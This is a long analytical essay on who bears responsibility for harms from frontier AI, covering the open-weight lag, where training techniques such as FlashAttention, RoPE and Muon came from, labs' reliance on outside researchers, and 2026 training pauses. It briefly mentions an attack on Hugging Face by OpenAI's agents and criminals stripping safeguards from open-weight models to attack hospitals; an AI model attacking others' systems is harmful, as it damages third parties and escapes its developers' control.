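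Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, though OpenAI and Google have released some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Chinese developers have little of the world's compute, and the six leading Chinese firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI nevertheless considers the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", since the best American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026. That may overstate it, because a small difference in score can represent several months of progress.

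### Responsibility beyond today's leaders

Suppose a law made only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta responsible for preventing harm from frontier AI. One of them trains a model that can break into hospital networks and puts it behind an effective filter. About six months later, a company outside the four publishes the parameters of a model that is just as good at break-ins. Criminals download it and remove its safeguards, and the first company's filter no longer protects the hospitals from that kind of attack.

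The leader in this example kept full control of its own model but lost control of the *capability*, meaning what the model could do. Responsibility that depends on control over a capability may therefore last only months, unless the leader finds another way to help.

Backward-looking responsibility is largely unaffected. If the leading company had released its model behind a weak filter, it couldn't excuse itself on the grounds that an open-weight model would soon have made the same attacks possible. Thompson rejects this excuse, and it is also factually weak here, because a hospital attacked in March would have been harmed six months earlier than if the attack had come in September.

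The forward-looking duty changes more. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Only the leading developers can give defenders that access, so their duty includes telling likely targets what the tests found and helping them fix weaknesses early. A developer that keeps a dangerous model locked away and tells nobody about it wastes this preparation time.

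The time can be very short for particular weaknesses. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The people who distribute browser updates can now do more to prevent such attacks than most AI researchers can.

A rule that covers only today's leaders or only closed models will miss some important developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Leaving out open models is odd, because an open-weight developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the model.

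Open-weight models also have benefits. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Users can also run such models without sending their data to anyone. Unlike a ban on open-weight models, a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it would preserve most of these benefits.

Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are also companies that decide what to train and what to publish. Adding them to the list of leaders makes it four names longer, but it doesn't make the field's hundreds of thousands of researchers responsible. The short lag therefore only slightly weakens the claim that the responsible developers are few enough to name.

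The claim that a regulator can hold them all accountable is weaker. A US senator can summon OpenAI's executives to a hearing, but has much less power over a company in Beijing that has already put its model on the internet. American and Chinese authorities would each have to regulate their own developers, and neither could be sure that the other was doing so. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. By then the developer has little control, and preventing harm is mostly up to the people who run the models and those who defend against them.

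## Where the techniques in frontier models came from

The case for holding the whole field responsible starts from the claim that, even if a dozen organisations train all the frontier models, they owe most of their methods to other people. The strongest version of this claim is that thousands of outside researchers drive progress at the frontier, while the companies supply the chips and the money. The published evidence supports part of this. Frontier developers take most of their known methods from outside their own company, but more often from other companies than from universities. A handful of methods may also account for most of the gains.

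### A catalogue of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run, from two open-weight models released in 2024: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Peter Barnett, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to find out whether limits on compute would slow the invention of better algorithms. His table also lists who invented each innovation.

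He looked at five models, because Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 builds on DeepSeek-V2. He included only methods that the developers had used or had cited as the inspiration for something they used. For each method, he added up the operations in every training run reported in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the chips. The training runs for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips.

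The catalogue covers no closed models, so it omits anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google invented and kept secret. It therefore probably understates the frontier developers' share. However, companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett thinks the list overstates China's share as a result.

The method also credits whoever introduced a technique and leaves out the earlier research behind it, which may include a good deal of university work. It leaves out most of the follow-up studies that showed a technique still worked in larger models, and companies are better placed to do those studies. It also omits failed experiments and post-training, the further training that follows the main run.

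### Universities, frontier developers and other firms

A recount of the table gives 7 academic innovations and 29 from industry. The academic ones include AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the model's parameters; byte-pair encoding, which splits words into common fragments; and RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. The oldest academic one, from 2014, is a way of dividing work inside a graphics chip.

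"Industry" is not the same as "the few labs", however. The table gives each paper's sector and country but not its employer. Sorting the papers by where most of the authors worked gives roughly this split:

| Where the innovation came from | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | AdamW, FlashAttention |
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | Transformer, Chinchilla scaling laws |
| Meta | 5 | Removing duplicate lines from web text |
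| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO |
| Nvidia | 3 | Tensor parallelism |
| Graphcore, Zhuiyi, ServiceNow and Sea | 4 | Rotary position embeddings (Zhuiyi) |
| OpenAI | 1 | Training a model to fill in missing text |
| University of Washington, Meta and Hugging Face together | 1 | Calculating with 8-bit numbers |

Google, Meta and OpenAI are frontier developers on almost any definition, and they account for 13 of the 36 papers on the list. Adding DeepSeek, whose models trail the leaders by some months, brings the total to 18, or half. Nvidia has trained one model above the EU's compute threshold, so a generous count could include it, for a total of 21. The frontier developers' share is therefore between 36% and 58%, compared with 19% for universities. Most of the rest came from firms that sell chips, software or cloud services. The split is approximate because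 some papers had authors from more than one institution.

A company can also borrow from a rival. Meta developed 4 of the 24 innovations in Llama 3, so together the two developers took 27 of the 36 innovations from others. Seven of those 27 came from universities, nine from other frontier developers, ten from other firms and one from the mixed group.

The five innovations that Meta and DeepSeek both use have even more varied origins. The Transformer came from Google, and ZeRO, which spreads a training run's memory needs across many chips, came from Microsoft. Byte-pair encoding and AdamW came from universities, and rotary position embeddings came from Zhuiyi, a Chinese software firm that is not on any list of frontier developers.

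The pattern is quite different for the eight of the 36 entries that date from 2024. DeepSeek developed five, Meta two and a university-led team one. The two companies may have been growing more self-sufficient, but a list like this will always make recent years look more self-reliant than they were, because a company can use its own invention in its next model straight away, while outside work takes time to spread.

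The catalogue gives little support to the idea that thousands of people contributed. Six of the 36 papers had just one or two authors, and Noam Shazeer of Google alone wrote one of them, on an improved building block called SwiGLU. The larger number is defensible only if it counts the people whose earlier work the papers relied on, including decades of published research, tests that others designed, and failed attempts that showed which ideas to avoid. This is a fair argument that the field as a whole made frontier AI possible, but it is much less useful for assigning blame, because a contribution that remote from any particular harm would count for very little in Lepora and Goodin's formula.

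### Two studies of earlier years

Large companies were already prominent sources of techniques in 2023. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, recorded which innovations had been adopted by each of the ten largest publicly documented language models up to June 2023. The models had adopted innovations from Google, not counting DeepMind, about three times as often as those from OpenAI, which came second. Meta and DeepMind came next. This study did include some methods from outside pretraining, such as instruction tuning, which it credits to OpenAI.

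Cottier and colleagues compare companies with one another, so their comparison provides little evidence about universities. They may also give companies some credit that universities deserve. For example, they list layer normalisation, a forerunner of RMSNorm, as a Google innovation, but all three of its authors were at the University of Toronto, and only Geoffrey Hinton also worked for Google.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares universities and companies using hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and 173 notable models. In 2022, industry-only teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic-only teams produced 2. Papers that industry teams published in 2015 were 74% more likely than academic papers to be among the most cited.

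Academic teams published more of the unusual papers, though. The study measured novelty by how rarely other papers combine the same references, and the median academic paper in 2020 was 2.8 times as atypical as the median industry paper. An unusual mix of references doesn't make a paper useful, so this is only indirect evidence that universities supply the ideas that companies later adopt. Liang and colleagues also found that industry teams disproportionately cited other industry teams. If that is still true, good university work may take longer to reach a frontier model, or never reach one.

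### The compute an invention takes

Universities have little compute, but for much of the period they could still take part in this work. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations used no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100 chips, which a well-funded university laboratory could own, would also have been enough hardware for about half.

Six of the seven academic innovations used fewer than 10^21 operations. Twelve entries in the table used more than 10^22, and only one of those was academic. Access to chips is also an obstacle. Nine of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because researchers could check them without training a whole model, but several of those nine needed a large number of chips at once. One Nvidia method for dividing a training run used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Universities produced only one of the nine innovations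 for spreading training across many chips, and even that team had access to the equivalent of about 400 H100s.

The number of operations used to develop an innovation has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed hardly any. The speed of the hardware used has grown about 2.1 times a year. Computation per dollar has grown only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers must be spending more. If these trends continued to 2028, developing the median innovation would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less computation than a frontier training run used in 2025, but probably more than most universities could afford.

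These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett expects that people with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of methods. The trend suggests that universities will find it harder to show that a technique works at the scale developers care about, but it doesn't prove that they will stop producing useful techniques.

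### FlashAttention

Three of the techniques show how a method gets from its inventors into a frontier model. The first began in a university. In a Transformer, the attention step compares each fragment of text with others to calculate how relevant they are to it. For a text of L fragments, this produces a table of L × L scores, so a text twice as long needs a table four times as large. Graphics chips have a small amount of very fast memory and a large amount of slower memory. Ordinary programs wrote the whole table to the slower memory and then read it back, and on typical hardware, moving this data took longer than the arithmetic.

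Tri Dao and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford, proposed a remedy in *FlashAttention* (2022). Their program loads one block of the data into fast memory, computes that block's part of the answer, updates a running total and moves on to the next block, so it never stores the full table. It gives exactly the same result as ordinary attention, unlike earlier shortcuts that only approximated it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a speed-up of two to three times. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the number of operations still grows with the square of the length.

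The FlashAttention experiments needed hardware equivalent to two or three H100s, and the method is in Barnett's list for Llama 3. It is therefore one of the best examples supporting the view that academics share responsibility for frontier AI, although it is also a very general tool.

### Rotary position embeddings

Attention on its own takes no account of order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same to it. Developers therefore have to add information about where each fragment stands. Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi proposed a neat way to do this in 2021. Attention compares two fragments by multiplying two lists of numbers, *q* and *k*. Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, take these numbers in pairs, treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turn the arrow by an angle proportional to the fragment's position. For one pair, with fragments at positions m and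 n, the comparison becomes

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · (R((n − m)θ)k)

where R is a rotation and θ sets how fast the arrows turn. The positions themselves drop out of the right-hand side, and only the distance between them, n − m, remains. The position of two fragments at places 5 and 8 therefore affects their comparison in the same way as if they stood at places 1,005 and 1,008.

Zhuiyi's experiments took about 10^20 operations, well within a university's means. EleutherAI, an open research group, wrote about the method on its blog in 2021. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use it. Meta later changed the speed of rotation so that its models could process much longer texts, and its experiments for that change used about a hundred times as many operations as Zhuiyi's.

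The history of RoPE complicates both sides of the argument. Its inventors worked for a company, so it doesn't count as an academic technique, but they had no say over any frontier model. In the hypothetical hospital case, their position would be much like the university group's.

### Muon

The third technique, Muon, is an optimiser too recent for the catalogue. An optimiser sets how far each parameter moves after each training step. AdamW does this for each parameter separately, while Muon handles a whole matrix of parameters together. Muon takes the running average of recent adjustments to the matrix and applies a short series of multiplications, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, to make the adjustment roughly equal in strength in all directions. Without this, a few directions can dominate the adjustment. AdamW is still used for parameters that don't form suitable matrices.

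According to the blogger varunneal, the optimiser Muon came from an open contest rather than a conventional laboratory project. The contest, the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, is to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors, distrusts papers with attractive results about new optimisers and has said, "I only trust speedruns." Jordan, Jin and five colleagues published *Muon* (2024) as a web page with free code. They claimed that the method needs substantially less data to reach the same result, an improvement of over 30%.

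Such contests also produce many smaller gains. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each, about 28 seconds in total. One of the larger savings came from a later version of FlashAttention.

A gain in a tiny model may disappear in a large one, and Moonshot did much of the work of testing whether Muon's would last. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and tuned the size of the updates. It then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion fragments of text. *Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot also had some luck, because the software of the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's models consist mostly of small matrices, which keeps the extra computation manageable.

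Jianlin Su, the inventor of RoPE, later joined Moonshot and was one of the people who explained its choice of Muon. Anyone sorting researchers into "outsiders" and "frontier developers" would have had to reclassify him when he joined.

Moonshot later used Muon for its Kimi K2 model, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, credits both Jordan's group and the team that scaled the method up. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports using it, with a correction for some attention scores that tend to grow too large. In tests on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. These developers and researchers all publish their methods, but whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses Muon isn't public.

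DeepSeek's report describes a similar division of labour for another borrowed method. Hyper-Connections, which Zhu and colleagues published, widen the paths that carry information past each layer of a network. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, so it restricted how the paths mix, which prevents signals from growing without limit. DeepSeek had to make this change to the outsiders' idea before it was useful in a very large model. This gives some support to the view that outsiders and developers share responsibility for the resulting model.

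### How much each method added

Counting techniques gives the Transformer the same weight as a small change to how a model handles 8-bit numbers. Weighing them properly would require knowing how much compute each has saved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms together reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

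In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods had produced that gain. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one fragment at a time. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

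They then added other people's estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment. That brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Their explanation is that some methods help more as models get larger. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the compute used in training, and that the exponent α is larger for Transformers (α_T) than for LSTMs (α_L). To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM then needs more compute by a factor proportional to

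C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

which keeps growing as C grows. If the Transformer's exponent were 20% larger, to take a made-up figure, each millionfold increase in compute would multiply its advantage by about 16.

In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8 times at a fairly high error to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a recipe for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, multiply the gain by another 3.7. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the two together account for 88%. Google developed the Transformer, and DeepMind, which Google already owned, developed the scaling laws. If these estimates are right, Google's inventions, including DeepMind's, matter more than everything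 the universities on the list produced.

But these estimates are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on extending a trend very far. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The reconstructed total is 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained that could include small contributions from many people. The method also counts only operations, so it would miss the benefit of FlashAttention, which saves time without changing the number of operations, and most of the benefit of RMSNorm in making training more reliable.

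Other researchers disagree about some of the numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for changes in the exponents and found the effect negligible. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, agree with Gundlach's team on the main point, that the Transformer's benefits grow with compute, but estimate its gain at only 20 to 50 times, using results from the original 2017 paper. Methods such as RoPE, FlashAttention and layer normalisation also worked in small models, where their combined gain was up to 3.5 times. For mixture-of-experts designs, the two teams' preferred figures are 7 and 2, so the estimate for any single method is rough.

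*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large amounts of compute because compute was growing. If so, a field with less compute would have looked for different methods, and might have found some that served it nearly as well.

The dependence on scale matters for responsibility because whoever uses an invention partly determines how much its inventor contributed. The team that trained the first Transformers on eight chips made a contribution that later grew with other companies' data centres. Dependence on scale also makes consequences harder to foresee. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can look modest in small tests but matter enormously in large ones. An academic with eight chips may not know whether their method is one of these, whereas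 a frontier developer has the resources to check.

### How long the frontier would have waited

Even a perfect measure of each method's value wouldn't show how much difference its inventors made, because someone else might have found it soon afterward. If someone else would have found it within six months, the inventors moved the frontier forward by six months at most. Thompson rejects this as an excuse, but it matters to the claim that outsiders *drive* progress.

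In December 2021, five months before Dao's FlashAttention paper, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google published a way to calculate attention without storing the whole table, and Meta used both methods. Their paper dealt with memory, while FlashAttention also made attention faster, but people at Google were clearly working on nearly the same idea. Without Muon, developers could have kept using AdamW and paid for somewhat longer training runs.

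Growth in compute can be used to roughly estimate such delays. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a developer without Muon's claimed 30% gain could have made up the difference in about two months. Making up for the absence of RoPE, FlashAttention and layer normalisation, a combined gain of 3.5 times, would have taken roughly eleven months. Making up for the absence of the Transformer, a gain of 352 times, would have taken a little over four years.

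This arithmetic makes the delays too long because it leaves out any substitutes that people would have invented. But investors would also have paid for fewer chips while the models were worse, and leaving that out makes the delays too short. The second error could be very large for the Transformer, because few people would have spent billions of dollars training LSTMs.

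## How far frontier labs still depend on outside researchers

The histories of RoPE and FlashAttention show what frontier developers gained from outsiders' work up to about 2024, but the developers may need outsiders less now. Since then, the leading labs have published less and begun using their own models for research tasks. The labs still depend on outsiders if they would do noticeably worse without outside papers, university-trained staff or shared tools.

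### What the labs no longer publish

According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of the most compute-intensive recent models. Of the 95 notable models in its early count for 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had withheld code.

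A mostly academic team compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the team rewrote many of the questions and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The new questions might explain the smaller drops, but probably not all of Meta's.

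The index is only a rough guide to secrecy about research, since few of its questions concern training methods and others cover water use or protection for whistleblowers. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model describes the model's optimiser and how DeepSeek made Hyper-Connections stable, which other researchers can build on. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points, while the paper's group averages imply about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. American companies score slightly higher than foreign ones mostly because they disclose more about the use of their models, such as usage policies, which is little help to someone who wants to improve a training method.

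In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had restricted publication of its own research through stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. That is a long delay in a field where the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

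Publishing less does not by itself make a lab less dependent on outside researchers, because the lab can still use their published work. Academics can no longer learn much from OpenAI's training runs, but OpenAI's staff can read an academic's paper the day it appears.

Over time, though, secrecy could make outside research less useful to the labs. RoPE and FlashAttention improve the Transformer, and their inventors could work on it only because Google had published the design. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have missed out on those improvements too. Academics who can't see how a closed model works may spend years on a problem that its developer has already solved.

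Companies also produced fewer of the most-cited AI papers, with 19 of the top 100 from 2022 but only 6 from 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. That count excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one must have been a collaboration. Universities led the list every year, but a citation mostly shows that other researchers found a paper useful, and those researchers may not work at a frontier lab.

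### Where the staff come from

Frontier labs depend on universities to train their researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure from Ahmed and colleagues that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Briefly's *New ranking* describes a chart of where OpenAI employees studied, in which Stanford leads by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The chart is based on online professional profiles and doesn't cover the whole workforce.

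The best data on movement out of American universities come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2021, the best-paid 1% earned $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. After leaving academia for good, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than sixfold.

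These figures are less informative about frontier labs than they look. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university, college, business school or computer training school. The growth in departures came mainly from young researchers who joined companies at least twenty years old with at least 1,000 employees, a group that OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to belong to. The earnings data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

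Reviewers for AI conferences help companies decide whom to hire, even if they think they are only judging papers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020. They compared authors whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

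The same study estimates that moves to top firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is about 1% of the AI papers published in 2013 and an even smaller share of those published in 2024, but the missing papers would have come from people the companies were keen to hire. A 2025 paper cited in Schneier on Security's *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than average researchers ten years into theirs. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after such a move. That finding is based only on published work, however, and companies may keep their most original results private.

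Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. The number of such staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

So the labs supply one another with experienced people, but they can't all grow by swapping staff. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, and even DeepMind hires about two. Some newcomers must come from universities or other companies, though Nolan doesn't report how many.

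Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that DeepMind's losses coincided with its stricter publishing rules, which may have put off research-minded staff. If he is right, secrecy makes it harder for labs to recruit. But Anthropic also withholds basic details of its largest models and has by far the best ratio of hires to departures. DeepMind employees also told Nolan about low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

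People often claim that hardly anyone can extend the frontier. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist gives a secondhand guess, from an AI technologist, that "maybe 100 people" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. According to the essay, which dates from early 2025, that number had since grown. Zeki's figure of 20,900 counts people with certain jobs, most of whom probably couldn't lead a large training run, so the true number could lie almost anywhere between the two.

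Some academics work for both universities and AI companies. Before ChatGPT, leading corporate labs often let established professors keep a part-time university post. Professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether this had become rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of income AI academics earned from second jobs began to rise around 2017, though their data don't cover most consulting work. A professor who advises a frontier lab may know enough about it to have the duties of an insider.

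### Tests, text and software

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on shared tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix faults in real software. University researchers led the work on both. A lab can use these tests to compare its models with its rivals', which would be difficult with a test that only its own models had taken.

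A test becomes unreliable once models have been trained on its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench problems, no longer usefully measured coding ability, according to The Decoder. Some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data. None of the companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders often can't tell when a test has stopped working. Labs can write replacements themselves, but customers have good reason to prefer tests that the seller didn't design.

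Labs also rely on outsiders for text. Wan and colleagues note that developers train almost all models on public data, including web pages, and that the supply is nearing its limit. Developers increasingly pay for licensed or newly written material, or have models generate it. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that generated text can fully replace human text in the main training run. Mixing the two can sometimes make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Most of the people who wrote the public text aren't machine learning researchers, so relying on them is a poor argument for holding the field responsible.

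Researchers outside the labs have more to offer in choosing and cleaning data. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI says the two get comparable results on several benchmarks and credits OLMo's carefully selected data. "Comparable" may be an overstatement, since OLMo 3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, while the other models shown in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) scored over 91%. Still, any lab can read about the method and try it on a bigger model.

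Closed labs don't publish their training code, so it is hard to tell how much open software they use. GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosts about 5.6 million AI projects, but most are personal or experimental. Only about 207,000 have ten or more stars, which users give to projects they like, and even a popular project may have no users at OpenAI. Better evidence comes from developers that publish their training methods, such as DeepSeek, which trained its V4 model with the Muon optimizer.

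### Labs that automate their own research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude if it reaches a level the company calls AL4, at which people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene, according to Help Net Security.

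Both companies chose their own definitions and measured their own results, and both have an interest in seeming to be ahead. The results also can't be compared, because Anthropic reported a share of its work and OpenAI reported that a system could do a certain kind of task. An OpenAI researcher had already said in July that GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns, according to The Information. The reporter was writing from a conference in Seoul, where young AI PhDs lined up around OpenAI's booth to talk to the company, which evidently still wanted to meet them.

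Neither claim is about dependence on outsiders. Anthropic's 26% is a share of its own work, and Claude could lead all of it while still taking its ideas from university papers. Automation might lead a lab to use more outside research. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took little compute to develop, so a lab with thousands of capable agents could test many published ideas soon after they appeared. It would then need any particular author less, though it would get more from the literature as a whole.

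Automating AI research would probably affect junior researchers first, because labs often give interns and new graduates well-defined tasks that take a few days. If labs hired fewer of them, universities would become less important as a source of staff. Experienced researchers who choose the questions would be safer for longer, though OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

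Outside researchers could use AI agents too, but they would have to rent them from the labs, on the labs' terms, or use open-weight models that are some months behind. They would still need chips to run the experiments. If the compute behind new methods keeps growing as Barnett found, a university that can't afford it won't gain much from having more ideas to test.

### The Open Frontier meeting

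On 30 June 2026, Konwinski's Laude Institute organised Open Frontier, a one-day "working meeting" of researchers, academics and company heads at the Exploratorium in San Francisco. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes overwhelming concern there that a few closed labs were gathering too much of the talent, compute and data. Participants considered the loss of talent real, and many thought China was winning.

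The people in the room had accepted an invitation from a prominent advocate of open research, so their mood is weak evidence of what people across the field think. But the University College London survey covered far more people and found similar unease about the industry's influence.

Konwinski told the meeting that the frontier "will not close on its own" but through decisions made by people like those present. "We are not spectators," he said. This is an unusual position for people who feel shut out, because it means accepting some responsibility for the exclusion. Professors who join closed labs and company heads who stop publishing make such decisions. But doctoral students who can't get enough chips to test an idea have not, nor have lecturers whose best students leave for higher pay.

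Konwinski's two claims are also in tension. The more completely the labs have taken over the frontier, the less outside researchers can change the outcome, and the weaker any duty based on that ability. He can reasonably answer that the takeover isn't complete. Labs still recruit at the field's conferences and read its papers, and researchers may have more influence now than they will once the labs automate more of the work.

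### If the labs stop needing the field

Secrecy shifts responsibility towards the developers. If a developer has never published a method, only that developer has the information that List's test requires, and outsiders can't warn anyone about a danger they can't see. A lab that keeps a method secret to protect its lead therefore can't reasonably blame the wider field for missing the problem.

Hiring keeps universities involved in frontier AI. Even if the labs stopped reading academic papers, a department that sends graduates to OpenAI would still shape what those graduates know about misuse when they arrive. It would have a duty to teach them about misuse for as long as the labs kept hiring. Outside test designers also keep some influence while the labs want results that customers will believe.

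If automation goes far enough, outsiders may contribute very little to future models, but they would still be responsible for what they had already contributed. In the earlier example, a university group published a training method in 2018. If the frontier lab replaces that method in 2028 with a secret one invented by its own model, criminals might then use the lab's next model to attack a hospital. The group would have contributed to this attack more remotely, because its method helped train the model that invented the replacement. Its part in the earlier attacks would be unchanged.

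Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what was foreseeable at the time, so the lab's later independence doesn't change how much the group is to blame for publishing in 2018. The group was hardly to blame in the first place, but a researcher who published a plainly dangerous method without a warning would still be to blame for doing so, even after every lab had stopped using it.

The duty to help prevent harm would change more. The university group can help while it understands the methods in current models, but it will become less useful as the labs replace those methods in secret. Access to the new models could restore its ability to help, and the labs have reason to provide it. Benefit is one of Miller's grounds for responsibility, and the labs have gained greatly from research that other people gave away.

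## Which group has been able to slow or redirect frontier AI

If being able to change an outcome gives someone a duty, it matters what each group has managed to change. The two leading developers stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026. Machine learning researchers have also acted together, but mostly on smaller matters such as journals and conference rules.

### What the developers paused in 2026

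Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for good results. Developers call each task, along with its software and scoring rules, an environment.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Varied; many runs of the Astra model were still paused on 18 August |
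| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not stated |
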